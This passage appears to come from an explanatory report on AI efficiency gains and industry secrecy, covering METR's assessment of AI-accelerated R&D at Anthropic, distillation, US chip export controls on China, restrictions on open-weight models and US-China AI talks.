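Investors could react to DeepSeek's savings because DeepSeek published them. The leading American developers disclose much less. Pilz and colleagues contrast OpenAI's detailed account of GPT-2 in 2019 with its GPT-4 report in 2023, which gave almost no information about architecture, data or algorithms. When developers don't publish new methods, the methods spread mainly through leaks, staff who change jobs and other researchers who make the same discovery.

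The contest model explains why the leaders keep their methods secret. A developer with a fourfold advantage expects a profit of 0.64P, which falls to 0.25P if it publishes its methods and its rival catches up. But by the same logic, DeepSeek should have kept its methods secret, since richer competitors could copy them. The model leaves out other motives for publishing, such as attracting engineers and customers. Gordon reports that Chinese developers accept lower profit margins to win market share and make their models a de facto standard.

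*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got rare access in 2026 to internal data at Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR's staff spent 11 weeks there and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models.

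A rough calculation suggests how large the hidden efficiency gains could be. Suppose Anthropic's physical training compute grows fourfold a year and its algorithms used to improve threefold a year, so that effective compute grew 12-fold. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace of capability gains requires effective compute to grow 144-fold a year. With physical compute still growing fourfold, algorithms would have to improve 36-fold a year, or about eightfold for a 1.4-fold speed-up. Both figures depend on the assumed growth rates, and the benchmarks may not track capability so closely.

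Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

Commercial secrecy also affected what the public learned about risk. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version put the central estimate only slightly below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning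 threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at the public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration became clear only when the unreleased models were included. An investor who relies on published claims therefore sees a biased sample of efficiency gains, mostly from companies with a reason to publish. A large saving at a leading developer might first appear as a better product, without a cost figure.

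Competitors can get around some of this secrecy through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3, according to Taboga. He doubts that distillation works well for long tasks, because a model trained this way has not learned to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. To the extent that a cheap model depends on distillation, its developer still needs another company to pay for developing the more expensive model it learns from.

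### Did DeepSeek show that export controls had failed?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. R1 led many people to conclude that the restrictions had failed or even helped Chinese developers. Mercer and colleagues wrote that American policy "may have inadvertently encouraged innovation", but they named the CHIPS Act, which mainly subsidises American chip factories. The Commerce Department set the export limits in separate rules.

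Dario Amodei argued in a January 2025 essay that export controls still mattered even though DeepSeek had trained V3 on only a few thousand chips. He expected the most powerful AI of 2026 and 2027 to need millions, and he thought the controls could stop China from getting that many even if they could not stop one company from getting thousands. He also thought developers would use efficiency gains to train better models, so chips would matter as much as before. His company, Anthropic, had a commercial interest in the controls.

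Lennart Heim, a co-author of the 2023 paper on compute efficiency, argued in a commentary for the research organisation RAND that it was too early to call the export controls a failure. DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules and could sell to China until the United States tightened them in October 2023. Heim expected a chip shortage to limit later how many customers Chinese companies could serve and how many experiments they could run.

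The cost of one training run is a poor test of either view, because the controls aim to limit a country's total compute. Suppose the controls halve the compute that Chinese developers can buy, and the shortage leads those developers to a method that doubles efficiency. The method restores their effective compute to its earlier level. But if they publish it and American developers adopt it, the Americans regain the twofold advantage that the controls gave them. Whether the controls have worked depends on whether Chinese developers would have found the method anyway, which nobody can observe.

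Both sides gained new evidence in 2026. The food-delivery company Meituan trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips, which Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Gordon would have been "inconceivable in October 2022". Another consultant, George Chen, said that one Nvidia chip costs as much as ten from Huawei or other Chinese makers, though he did not compare their performance. On the other side, Moonshot's pause in subscriptions fits Heim's prediction of an inference shortage, although a sudden rush of customers can overwhelm an American company too.

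After R1, the United States both tightened and loosened its controls on chip exports. In April 2025 the government required a licence to export the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China under the tighter rules. In May it dropped a Biden-era plan to limit chip exports to most of the world, and in the summer it agreed to let H20 sales resume in return for a share of the revenue. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200, and the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. These shifts suggest that DeepSeek's efficiency did not settle the debate in Washington over export controls. Trade negotiations and Nvidia's lobbying probably also influenced policy.

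### Open weights and the talks between Washington and Beijing

Governments have also restricted the models themselves, mostly over privacy and security. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech Republic did the same for its state administration in July. A bill to bar American federal agencies from using foreign adversaries' AI had not passed by August 2026, according to Taboga.

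K3 revived the question of whether to go further. On 24 July 2026, eight days after K3's release, Nvidia and a large group of American technology companies, including most of the country's AI developers, published an open letter defending open-weight models. Taboga writes that the letter highlighted the costs of a blanket ban, which would deny companies cheap models, protect American suppliers from competition and possibly slow the adoption of AI. The signatories also had commercial interests. Nvidia, for example, can profit when a Chinese model runs in an American data centre.

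Taboga recommends treating a model that a customer runs on its own machines differently from a service hosted in China. A model run this way need not send data to its developer, although it could still contain security flaws. Banning both would give up the savings from open weights to avoid a risk that mainly concerns hosted services.

Restrictions on American models can also help Chinese developers. In June 2026, US officials briefly disrupted some foreign users' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. A few days later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 and said that frontier intelligence "should not belong to only a few people". In July, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that China would continue to encourage open-source AI, and criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security too far. Beijing also supports its developers with state investment funds and vouchers for computing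 power. Taboga warns against assuming that this support explains any particular model's low price.

The two governments nevertheless began to discuss AI that autumn. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to the Chinese account, AI should remain under human control. These reported commitments don't limit how much compute either country can use.

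AI developers have asked for help in slowing down. A statement signed by the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others, and reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, said the world might need "the option to buy time". It warned that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. An agreement could relieve that pressure only if each side could tell whether the other was keeping to it, and efficiency gains make that harder. If a secret method cuts the compute needed to train a given model to a tenth, a limit on chips that once prevented anyone from training that model no longer does.
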